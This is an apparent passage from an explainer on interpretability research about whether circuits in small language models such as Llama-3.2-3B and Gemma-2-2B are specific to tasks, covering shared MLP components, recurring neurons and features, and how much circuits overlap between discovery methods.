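The reason is that these circuits share many of their components, most of which are MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are about 4 percent of the components but up to 41 percent of a circuit. Of the 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

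Whether these MLPs resemble keystone or dominant species again depends on how we measure abundance. They are few in number, but measured by weights they are dominant, like the trees in a forest, so we would expect removing them to harm every task.

Circuits made of neurons have the opposite weakness. They are fairly specific, but they contain only about 4 percent of the neurons that matter on one example. Removing these few recurring neurons still eliminates about half of a model's accuracy on average, beyond the loss from removing a random set.

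The keystone neurons would fail the specificity test because Ji and colleagues kept only neurons that were active on all four kinds of task. Removing them reduced the score on every benchmark to zero. Failing the test would not undermine the claim that a model needs these neurons for all of its tasks, but it would undermine a claim, based on Math500 alone, that they are mathematics neurons.

Both patterns had exceptions. Li and Subramani also compared pairs of tasks using a stricter definition, which counted a component as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in the circuit for every example. Removing the components that were in addition's circuit but not in the other task's eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition but only 25 percent on the other tasks. Some components can therefore be specific to a task even when the circuit as a whole is not.

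The exception in the other direction was completing sentences about two people with the right name, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied this task in Gemma-2-2B using features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples also made no difference, but removing the top-ranked features for each individual sentence reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next. Keeping only the recurring features would therefore discard the ones that produce the answer.

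The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. Circuits that edge attribution patching found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Switching methods would therefore usually change the list of components more than switching tasks. The study covers models of up to four billion weights on tasks with short answers, and larger models may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.
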